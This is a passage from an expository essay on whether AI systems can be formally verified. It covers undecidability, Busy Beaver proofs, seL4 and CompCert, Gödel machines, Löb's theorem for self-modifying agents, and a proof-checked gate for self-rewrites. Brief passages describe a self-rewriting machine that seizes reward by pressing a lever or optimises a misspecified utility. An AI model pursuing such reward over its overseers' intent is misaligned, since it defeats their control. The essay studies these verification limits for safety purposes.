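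If a definition says that a program fails if it ever does some forbidden thing, the construction used by Alfonseca and colleagues is more useful than Rice's theorem, because it applies even when the property is not semantic. It works as long as running a harmless computation first does not change whether the program passes.

### Who checks the checker?

Yampolskiy (2016) calls AI unverifiable in a different sense. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, he describes unverifiability as a basic limit on checking proofs, software and the behaviour of intelligent systems. A proof is only as trustworthy as the verifier that checked it. That verifier could contain a mistake, so a second has to check it, a third has to check the second, and so on without end. In practice, the chain stops at a person, whose brain nobody can verify. Yampolskiy concludes that more checking raises the probability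 that a proof is right but never brings it to 100%. He adds that AI cannot be verified because an AI system could itself serve as a verifier, and would then face the same regress.

The regress is real, but it applies to everything people know, including that 83 times 97 is 8,051, so it cannot show that general-purpose systems are harder to verify than other programs. It is also unrelated to undecidability. The halting problem would remain undecidable even if nobody ever made a mistake, and people can make mistakes about decidable questions. Someone who accepts a proof about an aircraft's control software despite the regress needs some other reason to reject a proof about an AI system.

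Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code, and calls such a program safe in every sense. He argues that the worst case matters more, and takes that case to be a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Showing that verification is impossible in that case requires an argument about self-improving systems, which the regress does not provide.

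Yampolskiy supports his view by quoting the verification researcher Gerwin Klein, who says that nobody can verify the safety of a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour, because nobody knows what it will do. A chess program is a counterexample to a broad reading of this claim. Its programmers often can't predict its moves, but they can prove that it only makes legal ones, so being unable to predict what a system will choose doesn't rule out proving limits on its choices.

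Gumbau Mezquita describes a similar regress. He argues that a supervisor able to audit a general-purpose AI system must itself be general-purpose, so it needs a supervisor too. This argument holds at most for a supervisor that has to judge every possible system without help. A proof checker can be a small program even if finding the proof took a large one. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that people can verify a single fixed system at one moment, and his objection concerns what happens after the system changes.

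### How working tools avoid the problem

Programmers use automatic checkers every day. A type checker checks that each operation receives data it can handle, for instance that a program never divides a word by a number. A static analyser looks for other faults without running the program. Like Dafny, checkers designed to be sound give up completeness, so they reject some good programs.

The programming language Java has a rule of this type. Its compiler rejects any program that might read a local variable before giving it a value. It rejects this one:

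```
static int f(int n) {
    int x;
    if (n % 2 == 0) x = 1;
    if (n % 2 != 0) x = 2;
    return x;
}
```

The code sets x to 1 if n is even and to 2 if n is odd. Every whole number is one or the other, so x always has a value when the function returns it. But the compiler treats the two conditions as independent, so it allows for a path where both are false and x never gets a value, even though no whole number can produce that path.

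A smarter compiler could recognise even and odd numbers, but conditions can involve any computation, so no compiler could recognise every impossible path. The programmer can fix this in a few seconds by replacing the second condition with `else`. The program does the same thing as before, and the compiler accepts it.

Every sound checker fails to approve some good programs. Pérez-Acle proves this by describing a program that looks for evidence that the checker approves it and opens the safe if it finds any. If the checker approved the program, the program would open the safe, and the checker would not be sound. So a sound checker never approves the program, and the program is good because it never opens the safe. This program is only slightly longer than the checker.

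The checker must miss infinitely many programs, because if it missed only finitely many, adding them to a list of exceptions would make it complete, which is impossible. But nobody needs a checker to approve every safe program. Pérez-Acle points out that a gatekeeper only needs a checkable list that contains every program it must let through and none that it must refuse. Such a list can exist even when perfect sorting is impossible, because nobody will ever want to run most safe programs.

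### Who chooses the program?

The theorem concerns a checker that must handle every program, but a developer needs only one program that does the job and that the checker accepts. When Java's compiler rejects a function, the developer rewrites it. The developer can also write the program so that it is easy to prove correct. Nothing guarantees that such a program exists for every task or that somebody can find it, but the halting problem does not rule it out. Fox quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who thinks we would fail if somebody handed us a highly intelligent machine and we had to work out how to control it, but says that fortunately people design the machines themselves.

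Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper is closer to the situation the theorem describes, because it has to judge programs that others wrote and cannot rewrite them. A supplier who knows how the gatekeeper works may also design programs to defeat it. Even so, the gatekeeper can refuse any program it cannot verify. It can also require the supplier to deliver a proof with the program, which is called proof-carrying code. This helps because checking a proof always finishes, while searching for one may go on forever.

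The developers of a large AI model are somewhere in between, because they choose how to train it but nobody selects its parameters to make a proof easy. Fox notes how little people understand about how the most advanced models work, and fears that future ones may be as opaque as if they had come from outer space. Developers who want to verify a finished model are then not much better off than someone who received it from a stranger. But they can train a different model, and they write the ordinary software that determines which of the model's outputs have any effect.

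## Can one particular program be proved correct?

Someone who has to approve one program doesn't need a method that works for all programs. For example, whether Pérez-Acle's Goldbach program ever opens the safe is a single yes-or-no question. It can't be undecidable, because either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, though nobody knows which. For a single program, the important questions are whether a proof of its correctness exists and whether somebody can find it.

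### A program that runs forever without a proof

Every proof starts from axioms. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, implies that any set of axioms T that meets three conditions cannot prove some true statements about programs. A program must be able to list the axioms, T must be strong enough to describe step by step what programs do, and T must be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any such T, there is a program that never halts, but T cannot prove that it never halts.

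defuse.ca's *godel second incompleteness theorem by turing machines* describes such a program, M, which receives the text of any program X:

1. Go through all possible proofs in T, one after another.
2. If one of them proves that X never halts when it receives its own text, halt.

When M runs on its own text, it searches for a proof in T that this run never halts. If M found one, it would halt, and T could also prove that it halts, because such a proof only has to list the run's finitely many steps. T would then prove both a statement and its negation. So if T is consistent, M never finds a proof and runs forever, but T cannot prove that M runs forever.

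The argument in the last paragraph proves that M never halts, but it assumes that T is consistent. If we add that assumption to T as an axiom, the larger set of axioms can prove that M never halts. But there is then another program like M that the larger set can't prove never halts. So a statement is unprovable only relative to a particular set of axioms.

If a program halts, a record of its run proves that it does, so any program whose halting can't be proved or disproved must run forever. Scott Aaronson's blog post *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870* explains that when a machine runs forever without settling into a simple loop, somebody has to find a mathematical reason why it can't halt.

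### How small can a hard program be?

M is an artificial program, so small programs might still always have proofs. The Busy Beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó posed in 1962, is a way to test this. S(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and only the symbols 0 and 1 can take before halting, if it starts on a tape full of zeros. Machines that never halt are left out. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

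Anyone who knows S(n) can find out whether an n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps. If it is still running after that, it will never halt. So no program can calculate S(n) for every n, but people can still try to prove individual values.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) uses the proof assistant Rocq to prove that S(5) is 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that runs for that many steps in 1989, and a year later Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove it was the longest-running five-state machine that halts. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines. Leaving out those that differ from others only in unimportant ways, such as the names of their states, reduces the number to 181,385,789.

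Programs that each recognise one family of machines settled almost all of these, but 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of the 13 behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it enters an endless loop. The Rocq proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July 2026 to translate the proof for all but two machines into Lean, and the last of those two followed 11 days later. Rocq and Lean have now both checked the result for every five-state machine, although the general problem is undecidable.

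With six states, the answer is still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* counts 608 unresolved machines as of 30 October 2026, treating equivalent machines as one. Running them for longer won't settle them all, because some six-state machines take far too long to halt. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that a 2022 lower bound on S(6) already had more digits than the universe has atoms, and that one contributor raised the bound twice in June 2025.

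One of the unresolved machines, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and keeps multiplying by 1.5, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It also keeps a counter, which starts at 0, rises by 2 for each even number and falls by 1 for each odd one. The machine halts only if the counter drops below 0. If even and odd numbers turn up about equally often, the counter rises by an average of 0.5 per number, so Antihydra almost certainly runs forever. But nobody has proved that the counter never drops below 0.

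Even an exact description of what a machine does may not settle whether it halts. The Russian news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) describes a system from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge, based on the language model Gemini. The system found rules that summarise many steps at once for 11 six-state machines and proved them in Lean, but it is still unknown whether those machines halt.

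An open question can still have a proof that nobody has found. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is false. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, in the newsletter thezvi, reports that Alpöge and Claude have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and that the Lean community has verified it. If the report is right, the 744-state machine has been proved never to halt.

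For some machines, the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle the question. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, constructed the first explicit example, with 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known example had 432 states by August 2025, and the number fell four more times in October 2026, the last three with help from language models.

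The current record is a 215-state machine that Vladimir Reshetnikov published on 21 October 2026. It goes through all proofs in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 equals 1. If ZF is consistent and proves nothing false about programs, it can neither prove nor disprove that this machine halts. The same is true of ZFC, because it proves exactly the same machines non-halting as ZF does.

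The smallest such machine therefore has between 6 and 215 states, and Aaronson has conjectured that the standard axioms don't determine S(20). A machine with 215 states has 430 rules of about 10 bits each, so the program takes up about half a kilobyte. Even a program this short isn't guaranteed to have a proof. But this machine was designed to depend on the consistency of ZF, and the correctness of a sorting routine doesn't depend on that.

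### Chaitin's theorem

Gregory Chaitin found another kind of unprovable statement, about complexity. *Large Limits to Software Estimation* (Lewis, 2001) states his theorem that a formal system whose axioms take N bits cannot prove that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above c, if c is much greater than N.

The proof uses another search. A program goes through all proofs in the system until it finds one showing that K(x) > c for some string x, then prints x and stops. The program has to contain the axioms, the number c and some fixed code.

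Suppose the axioms and the fixed code take 10,000 bits, and c is 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write. If the search succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would have printed a string that was proved to need more than 1,000,000 bits. The proved statement would be false, and the steps of the search would give a proof within the system that it is false. A consistent system therefore has no proof that a particular string needs more than 1,000,000 bits.

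Ordinary axioms easily prove that almost all records of a million coin tosses have a complexity close to a million bits. With the figures above, though, they could not prove for any particular record that its complexity is even 11,000 bits. They also could not rule out that some 11,000-bit program generates the 112 billion bits of parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model, although nobody would expect such a program to exist.

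The limit applies only to proofs that a string is complex. Such a proof has to rule out every short program, including those that run for a very long time before they print anything. Proving that a string is simple only requires running a short program that prints it.

### Legg's theorem on what nobody can prove

Chaitin's argument also applies to general-purpose predictors, because Legg's length theorem implies that they must be complex. Legg considers any consistent formal system F that can express the statement "predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n". For each such F there is a number m such that, for every n above m, F cannot prove this statement about any predictor, even though it is true of some.

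The proof again takes the form of a search:

1. Fix n, and write a program that goes through all proofs in F. It looks for a proof that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If it finds one, it prints that predictor and stops.
2. The program consists of a description of F, some fixed code and the number n. Only the part that states n grows, and it takes little more than log2(n) bits. If the search prints p, then K(p) is at most about log2(n) plus a constant.
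3. By the length theorem, a predictor that learns all these sequences has a complexity of at least n minus a constant.
4. As n grows, it soon exceeds log2(n) plus any constant. Beyond some m the two limits contradict each other, so the search never finds a proof.

Step 3 requires F's theorems about p to be true. If F can also prove the length theorem, it is enough for F to be consistent, because a false theorem about p would mean that F proves both that p is complex and that a short program prints it.

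For reasonable choices of formal system and programming language, Legg estimates that m is around 1,000, so the limit is low.

Legg's predictor contains a number h, which is the count of programs of at most n bits that print forever. Ordinary axioms are enough to prove that the predictor works if h is correct. For large n, the proof can't be completed, because those axioms can't prove that any particular number is the correct value of h.

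A program can be proved to have very broad ability. Legg's short predictor provably learns every sequence that is not extremely slow to compute, although it is far too slow to use. Legg nevertheless concludes that mathematics cannot discover very powerful predictors, and that developing them must at some point become mainly experimental. This is right for predictors that have to learn every sequence up to a high complexity, but that is an unusually strict form of generality.

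### Proving generality and proving a limit on behaviour

A developer may need to prove only that a system never does one particular thing, not that it can learn everything. Legg's theorem does not apply to this more limited proof.

Suppose a predictor proposes actions, and a short piece of code carries out each one only if it is on a list of permitted actions. A proof that the system never performs any other action has to show that this code checks the list correctly and that the predictor has no other way to act. It doesn't have to mention what the predictor has learned, so it would stay the same if somebody replaced the predictor with one a thousand times larger or one far beyond Legg's limit.

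The code must be able to check the property, and the list must be correct. Listing harmless emails is harder than listing legal chess moves. So the difficulty of proving safety depends mostly on the property, although the theorem still rules out a proof of complete generality.

### How a loop invariant works

To prove something about a program that runs for an unknown number of steps, programmers look for a statement that stays true throughout. This Python program calculates the square of a whole number n, which must be 0 or more, by adding odd numbers:

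```
total = 0
k = 0
while k < n:
    total = total + 2*k + 1
    k = k + 1
```

For n = 4, the total goes 0, 1, 4, 9, 16. To cover every n, the proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after each pass. Here the invariant is that total equals k² and k is at most n.

- **Before the loop**, total and k are both 0, and 0 is 0². Since n is not negative, k is at most n.
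- **During a pass**, the program adds 2k + 1 to a total of k², which gives k² + 2k + 1, or (k + 1)². It then raises k by 1, so total equals k² again. The loop only runs when k is less than n, so k is still at most n afterwards.
- **After the loop**, k is no longer less than n. Since it is at most n, it equals n, and the total is n².

The program also finishes, because n − k falls by 1 in each pass and the loop stops when it reaches 0.

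Almost all of the programs that Blanchard and colleagues wrote to decide whether families of five-state machines halt use the same idea. They look for a set of situations that includes the machine's starting situation but none in which it halts, and from which every step leads to another situation in the set. If such a set exists, the machine never halts.

Checking an invariant is usually routine, but finding one can be as hard as any problem in mathematics. A proof for Antihydra would need a property of the sequence that keeps the counter from falling below 0, and nobody has found one.

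### Why it helps to write the proof with the program

A programmer who writes a loop normally has a reason for thinking that it works, and the invariant is an exact version of that reason. In a 1972 lecture, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra advised programmers to develop a program and its proof together, rather than write the program first and prove it afterwards. If one version is hard to prove, they can choose another.

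A programmer may not know whether a loop always ends, but adding a counter that stops it after a million passes makes this easy to prove. The changed program may sometimes have to report that it found no answer, so the specification must allow for that. Gödel's theorem guarantees that some programs have no proof, but programmers don't have to use those programs.

### Two large programs with proofs

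The operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert show that software in practical use can be proved correct. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides what other programs may access. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a particular processor.

Gerwin Klein, whose doubts about unpredictable systems Yampolskiy quotes, led the proof of the seL4 kernel. In 2009, he and his colleagues published the proof, which used the proof assistant Isabelle to show that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote the CompCert compiler in Rocq and proved that the compiled program behaves as the source code requires, a result Leroy also described in 2009.

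| | seL4 (2009) | CompCert (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly | About 6,000 lines of Rocq |
| Proof | About 200,000 lines, including libraries | About 32,000 lines |
| Effort | About 20 person-years for the proof, including 9 for tools and methods | About 3 person-years |
| Main assumptions | The C compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware work correctly | The definitions of C and the processor's instructions are right; Rocq, the assembler and the linker work correctly |

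Klein's team designed the kernel with the proof in mind. They first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language that suits mathematical reasoning, and avoided features of C that complicate proofs. Testing had found 16 faults in the C code. The proof exposed another 144, and the team made 54 further changes only to make the proof easier.

In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein showed how to check the compiled kernel against the C code, so the proof no longer depends on the compiler. The proof still depends on the hardware, and a correct kernel can leak information through the time its operations take.

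Independent tests suggest that the CompCert proof prevents bugs in practice. Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported in 2011 that they had found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no case in which its verified part produced wrong code. The bugs they did find in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover.

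Both programs are also general. seL4 can run programs that its developers never saw, including malicious ones, and CompCert accepts an unlimited number of source programs. The proofs cover this variety because they concern what the kernel permits and how the compiler translates, so nobody needs to know what the other programs are for. A kernel of this kind can also help ensure that a predictor can act only through the code that checks its list.

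Proving a program correct takes a lot of work. seL4 has about 23 lines of proof for each line of C. At the same ratio, the 535,496 lines that the Bun team translated would need about 12 million lines of proof. Language models may greatly reduce this work, as the quick translation of the Busy Beaver proof suggests. But that translation started from a complete proof of an exact statement, and a new program has neither a proof nor an exact statement of what to prove.

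### Can a trained network have the same advantage?

Training normally selects a neural network's parameters for good answers rather than easy proofs, so the developers have no invariants to write down. They also have no exact specification for most of what a large model does.

An ordinary network always halts when calculating one output, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. Any difficulty in proving something about that output comes from the huge number of possible inputs and from not knowing what the intermediate numbers mean.

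The five-state machines are a useful comparison because nobody designed them either. Blanchard and colleagues call them algorithms in the wild and compare them to deep-sea life, which people find only by exploring. All of them turned out to have proofs, so a program can have a proof without having an author who understands it. But the proof for Skelet #17 took about 700 lines for each of the machine's 10 rules, compared with 23 lines for each line of seL4. Skelet #17 was one of the hardest cases, and automatic methods handled nearly all the others. Even so, adding a single state produces machines that nobody has been able to settle. A large network has billions of parameters, though training may give it regularities that an arbitrary machine lacks.

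Developers can recover part of the advantage by making provability one of the aims of training. They can favour networks for which a verifier succeeds and train again if it fails, much as a programmer rewrites a function until Java's compiler accepts it. This works only for properties that they can state exactly and that the verifier can handle. They can also ask a model to write an ordinary program together with its proof. A sorting routine from a language model can have the same two conditions, kind of invariant and proof as one that a person wrote, even if nobody can prove anything about the model itself.

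## What happens when a system reasons about itself or rewrites itself?

A model that writes programs and proofs can also work on its own code. It may have to judge a program that contains it, or write the version that will replace it. There are several arguments that a machine faces limits here that a person does not, or that no guarantee about a system can hold once the system starts to change itself.

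### A question that a system cannot answer about itself

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

1. It is safe, meaning that it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know".
2. It is trusted, meaning that people assume it is safe.
3. It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a task, the system has at least some chance of solving that task too.

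Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, the version published at the 2026 FORC conference, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". It also ties trust to a particular group of people. The central proof is the same, but the new terms fit it better because a system that never makes a false claim can still do harm.

The proof uses the task of deciding whether a program always stops. Suppose A is an AI system that receives the text of a program and returns "stops", "doesn't stop" or "don't know". In the simplest case, A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. The following program runs A on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what A predicts:

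```
def godel_program():
    if A(godel_program) == "stops":
        while True:
            pass
    return 0
```

1. If A returns "stops", the program loops forever, so A has made a false claim.
2. If A returns "doesn't stop", the program returns 0 and stops, so A has again made a false claim.
3. If A is accurate, it must therefore return "don't know", and the program returns 0 and stops.

Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow these steps and conclude that the program stops, thereby solving a task that A cannot. The program resembles the one in the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, but A may abstain, whereas the checker in that proof had to answer every time. The theorem concerns what other people can work out from the fact that A never makes a mistake.

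The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes run forever. Instead of running A, its program takes another program P and a record T of a run of A on P, and checks that A could have produced T. If T passes this check and ends in "stops", the program runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns the result with the word "Not" in front. Otherwise it returns 0. Checking a finite record always finishes, and if A is accurate, running P does too, so this program stops on every input.

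Suppose some possible run of A ended in "stops" for this program. Given its own text and the record of that run, the program would have to return its own output with "Not" in front. No finite output equals itself with an extra word, so the program would never return anything, and A's answer would be false. An accurate A therefore has zero chance of answering "stops".

A time limit does not remove the problem. A program can run A to check whether the program itself will stop within T steps, and stop as soon as A returns "no". If A returned "no" well before T steps had passed, the program would stop in time and A would be wrong. An accurate A must therefore run for almost T steps or answer "don't know". If T is 10^27, running that long would take about 30 years on a computer that carries out 10^18 steps a second. A person who assumes that A is accurate can prove in a few lines that the program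 does not stop within T steps, because if it did, A would have returned "no" and been wrong.

The 2026 version extends the result to other semantic properties, such as never entering a harmful state, provided that running A does not affect the property. It also relaxes the accuracy requirement. If a system answers "halts" with probability p only when the true probability of halting is within 0.25 of p, it still always abstains on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

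### What the person knows that the system cannot use

The person's proof assumes only that A is accurate. A cannot act on that assumption here, because if it reasoned in the same way and returned "stops", the program would loop forever and the assumption would be false.

A second AI system can give the same proof if it assumes, as a person would, that A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that developers could train a new version of A to recognise this program, but then another program defeats the new version.

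A person can also be in A's position. Suppose that Alice never makes a false claim about programs, and that some program can simulate her answers. Another program runs this simulation on its own text and does the opposite of what Alice predicts. Bob, who trusts Alice, can prove that this program stops, but Alice would be wrong if she said so. By Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, Alice is not a human-level reasoner either.

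The theorem is correct, but it depends heavily on a very demanding definition, which requires a system to match every person on every task, including tasks built around the system's own answers. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior, and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also suggest, more speculatively, that programs which call the system may arise naturally once systems are general-purpose. For example, a company might ask a model to check software that uses the same model. If the model occasionally answered "don't know", that would be a nuisance, but someone else could check the software.

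The person's conclusion also depends on trusting that A makes no mistakes. Panigrahy and Sharan allow this trust to rest on tests, which may be incomplete. If A does make mistakes, the program may run forever, which would make the person's conclusion false.

### Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher John Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 drew a much stronger conclusion from Gödel's theorem. They argued that people can see that the theorem's statement about a consistent set of axioms is true, even though those axioms cannot prove it, so human mathematicians can do something that no machine can.

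The earlier program M, which searches for a proof in T that it never halts, shows where Lucas and Penrose's argument fails. People can establish only that if T is consistent, M runs forever, and T can prove that too. To conclude that M runs forever, they would also have to know that T is consistent. Most mathematicians readily assume this about the standard axioms. But Lucas and Penrose need a machine that reproduces everything a human mathematician can do to be consistent, and nobody knows how to confirm that such a machine would never contradict itself.

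People contradict themselves, and a machine that reasoned like a person might too, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to it. Panigrahy and Sharan note that a core objection in this debate, going back to Turing, is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Their theorem avoids this difficulty by explicitly assuming that people trust the system and that it deserves the trust. The theorem does not show that people can do anything that machines in general cannot.

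### The "infinite choice barrier"

An argument that appeared online in 2025 is meant to prove that AGI is impossible because of an "infinite choice barrier". It concerns a program that always gives an answer, and an infinite set of decision problems that each have a best answer. For any margin of error, the program supposedly misses the best answer to some problem by at least that margin. The proof's reasoning is that staying within the margin on every problem is a non-trivial semantic property, so by Rice's theorem it is undecidable, and therefore no program has it.

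The last step does not follow. Whether a program adds 1 to its input is also undecidable, but many programs do so. The proof contradicts its own conclusion, because Rice's theorem applies only to non-trivial properties, and a property is non-trivial only if some program has it. Using the theorem here therefore assumes that a program within the margin exists.

No program can solve every case of some problems, such as the halting problem, but nobody has shown that people can either. Under the argument, people can decide without any guarantee and may be wrong, while a program must be nearly right every time, even though a program can also guess.

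A system with a fixed set of symbols can form new concepts, because a new concept needs a new combination of symbols, and there is no limit to the number of combinations. Another part of the argument is the claim that such a system cannot form new concepts, so an AI system trained on Newton's physics could never arrive at Einstein's relative time. But Einstein wrote his theory in ordinary letters and mathematical symbols.

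The argument's last claim is that learning fails where extreme events are so common that the average outcome is infinite. The average of past data never settles on a fixed value in such cases, but a program can estimate the median instead, and people have to learn from the same data.

### A machine that proves its rewrites useful

Being unable to answer some questions about itself does not stop a system from improving itself. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a system that may rewrite any part of its software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful:

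1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs.
2. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a measure of utility, such as the total reward the machine can expect during its lifetime.
3. The search looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now gives more utility than carrying on with the current software.
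4. When the search finds such a pair, the machine runs the new program, which can replace all the software, including the proof search.

A Gödel machine's software must contain a description of itself, which is possible because a program can print its own text. Its proof search is a form of Levin search, so it starts with an enormous constant factor, as Hutter's algorithm does. Unlike Hutter's algorithm, which can never change its own proof search, a Gödel machine can replace a slow search with a faster one if it proves that this is worthwhile.

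If the machine keeps its current software, it also continues the search, so a proof in step 3 has to show that switching now is better than waiting for anything the search might find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls every switch "globally optimal", provided that the axioms are consistent. This optimality applies only to what the axioms describe, so if the utility measure rewards the wrong behavior, the machine becomes provably better at that behavior.

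Some of the proofs could be short. Doubling the speed of a subroutine may clearly be worth the moment it takes to install the change, even if nobody can calculate the utility of making the change or of leaving the code alone. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine starts with the time-limited version of AIXI, which earns no reward during its very long set-up phase. If the axioms state that repeatedly pressing a lever brings the highest possible reward, a short proof shows that the machine should interrupt the set-up and press the lever.

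A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement that it cannot prove useful with its axioms, time and memory. People often adopt changes without proof because tests have given them good reason to expect an improvement. Schmidhuber therefore goes too far in thinking that the machine's limit should not worry anyone because, if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either".

### Löb's theorem

When a system rewrites itself, the new version may make further rewrites using the same axioms. To approve the first rewrite, the system therefore needs some confidence that whatever the new version later proves will be true. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem limits how much of that confidence the axioms can provide.

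Let T be a set of axioms of the kind that Gödel's theorems cover, and let S be any statement. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S.

Someone who believes T will accept "if T proves S, then S is true" for every S. But T itself can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency:

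1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Add the axiom "S is false" to T, and call the result T′. Since S is false according to T′, it follows in T′ that T does not prove S.
3. If T does not prove S, adding "S is false" to T causes no contradiction. So T′ proves that T′ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent T′ can prove this, so T′ is inconsistent.
5. Adding "S is false" to T therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that T proves S.

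### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-modifying AI in 2013. Suppose an agent takes an action only after it has proved in T that the action is safe. It could build a faster successor that follows exactly the same rule and uses the same T. But building the successor is itself an action, so it needs a proof:

1. The agent has to prove that everything the successor does will be safe.
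2. It cannot go through the successor's actions one by one, because the point of a more capable successor is that it will find actions the agent has not thought of. Researchers call this kind of general reasoning about a more capable system Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge.
3. The agent does know the successor's rule. If the successor takes an action b, then T proves that b is safe.
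4. To conclude that b really is safe, the agent needs the statement "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves that statement only for actions that it already proves safe. To rely on it for every action, the agent would need T to prove every action safe, including the harmful ones.

The agent therefore cannot approve the successor, even though the successor is as careful as the agent. The agent has the same difficulty relying on its own future decisions. *Tiling Agents*, an online reference entry, calls this the Löbian obstacle. "Tiling" means that an agent produces further agents that keep its properties, like repeated tiles in a pattern.

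The obstacle affects only approval in advance. If the successor supplies an actual proof that b is safe, the agent can check it line by line and then has its own proof.

### Partial remedies

One remedy is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let T1 be T plus the axiom that any action T proves safe is safe. Define T2 from T1 in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T1 can approve a successor that uses T, and an agent that uses T2 can approve one that uses T1. An agent that starts with T10 can therefore have a line of ten successors, but each reasons from weaker axioms than the one before, and the last, which uses T, cannot approve another agent that uses T. This makes the remedy poorly suited to a system that is supposed to keep improving.

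Removing the obstacle completely would be dangerous in another way. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button, and may wait only if it can prove that its later self will make sure the button gets pressed. If the agent could fully trust its later self, it could wait today because tomorrow's version would make sure of it. Tomorrow's version could wait for the same reason, and nobody would ever press the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

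Another remedy is to stop requiring proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can consider it 99.9% likely that its successor's proofs are right without proving it. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. These results concern idealised agents, and small doubts can add up. If each of 1,000 successors independently has a 99.9% chance of keeping a property, the chance that all of them keep it is about 37%.

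Designers can also prevent the system from changing the program that approves its new versions. The system then never has to prove that a replacement for that program can be trusted.

### Does a safety property survive the next rewrite?

Gumbau Mezquita starts from a rewriting rule, a program that takes any system's text and returns the text of its next version. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next version keeps the same status, safe or unsafe.

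The theorem assumes that what the next version computes depends only on what the current version computes, not on how its code is written. It also assumes that the rewrite rule turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one, and that a program that never answers anything counts as unsafe both before and after the rewrite.

Under these conditions, keeping the same status is a semantic property. It is non-trivial because the program that never answers has it and the system that goes from safe to unsafe does not. Therefore, by Rice's theorem, it is undecidable.

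Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can decide whether a system already known to be safe will stay safe, but one of his own examples shows that this does not follow. In that example, a system is safe if it answers every input. The rule produces a new version that keeps the old answer to the input 0 and never answers anything else, so no new version is safe. Whether the current system is safe is undecidable, but once it is known to be safe, the answer to whether it will stay safe is always "no", and an algorithm can return that.

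A different example does support the claim for some rules. Suppose a system is safe if it answers 0 to the input 0, and the rule makes the next version give each number n the answer the old version gave n + 1. For any program M and input w, we can build a system that answers 0 to the input 0 and, on any other input, simulates M on w and answers 0 if the simulation stops. This system is safe, but its next version is safe if and only if M stops on w. An algorithm that could always determine whether a safe system stays safe under this rule would therefore solve the halting problem.

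### Can only narrow systems stay certified?

Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system that no longer changes what it computes, and he calls such a system narrow. But if a system answers every input and each rewrite adds 1 to all its answers, every rewrite changes what the system computes, and it still answers every input after any number of rewrites. An unchanging system also need not be narrow, since the universal machine is fixed and can run any program.

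A more useful test of his conclusion is a system with a fixed gate:

1. People prove that the first version meets a specification.
2. The current version can propose any new version, but it has to supply a proof that the new version meets the same specification.
3. A proof checker that no version can alter checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the gate installs the new version. In the meantime, or if the proof fails, the old version keeps running.

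Every version that runs then has a valid proof, however many versions there are and however much they differ in other respects. This applies proof-carrying code to rewrites. As long as the axioms prove nothing false about programs, the gate never replaces a safe system with an unsafe one, so Gumbau Mezquita's theorem does not cover the gate.

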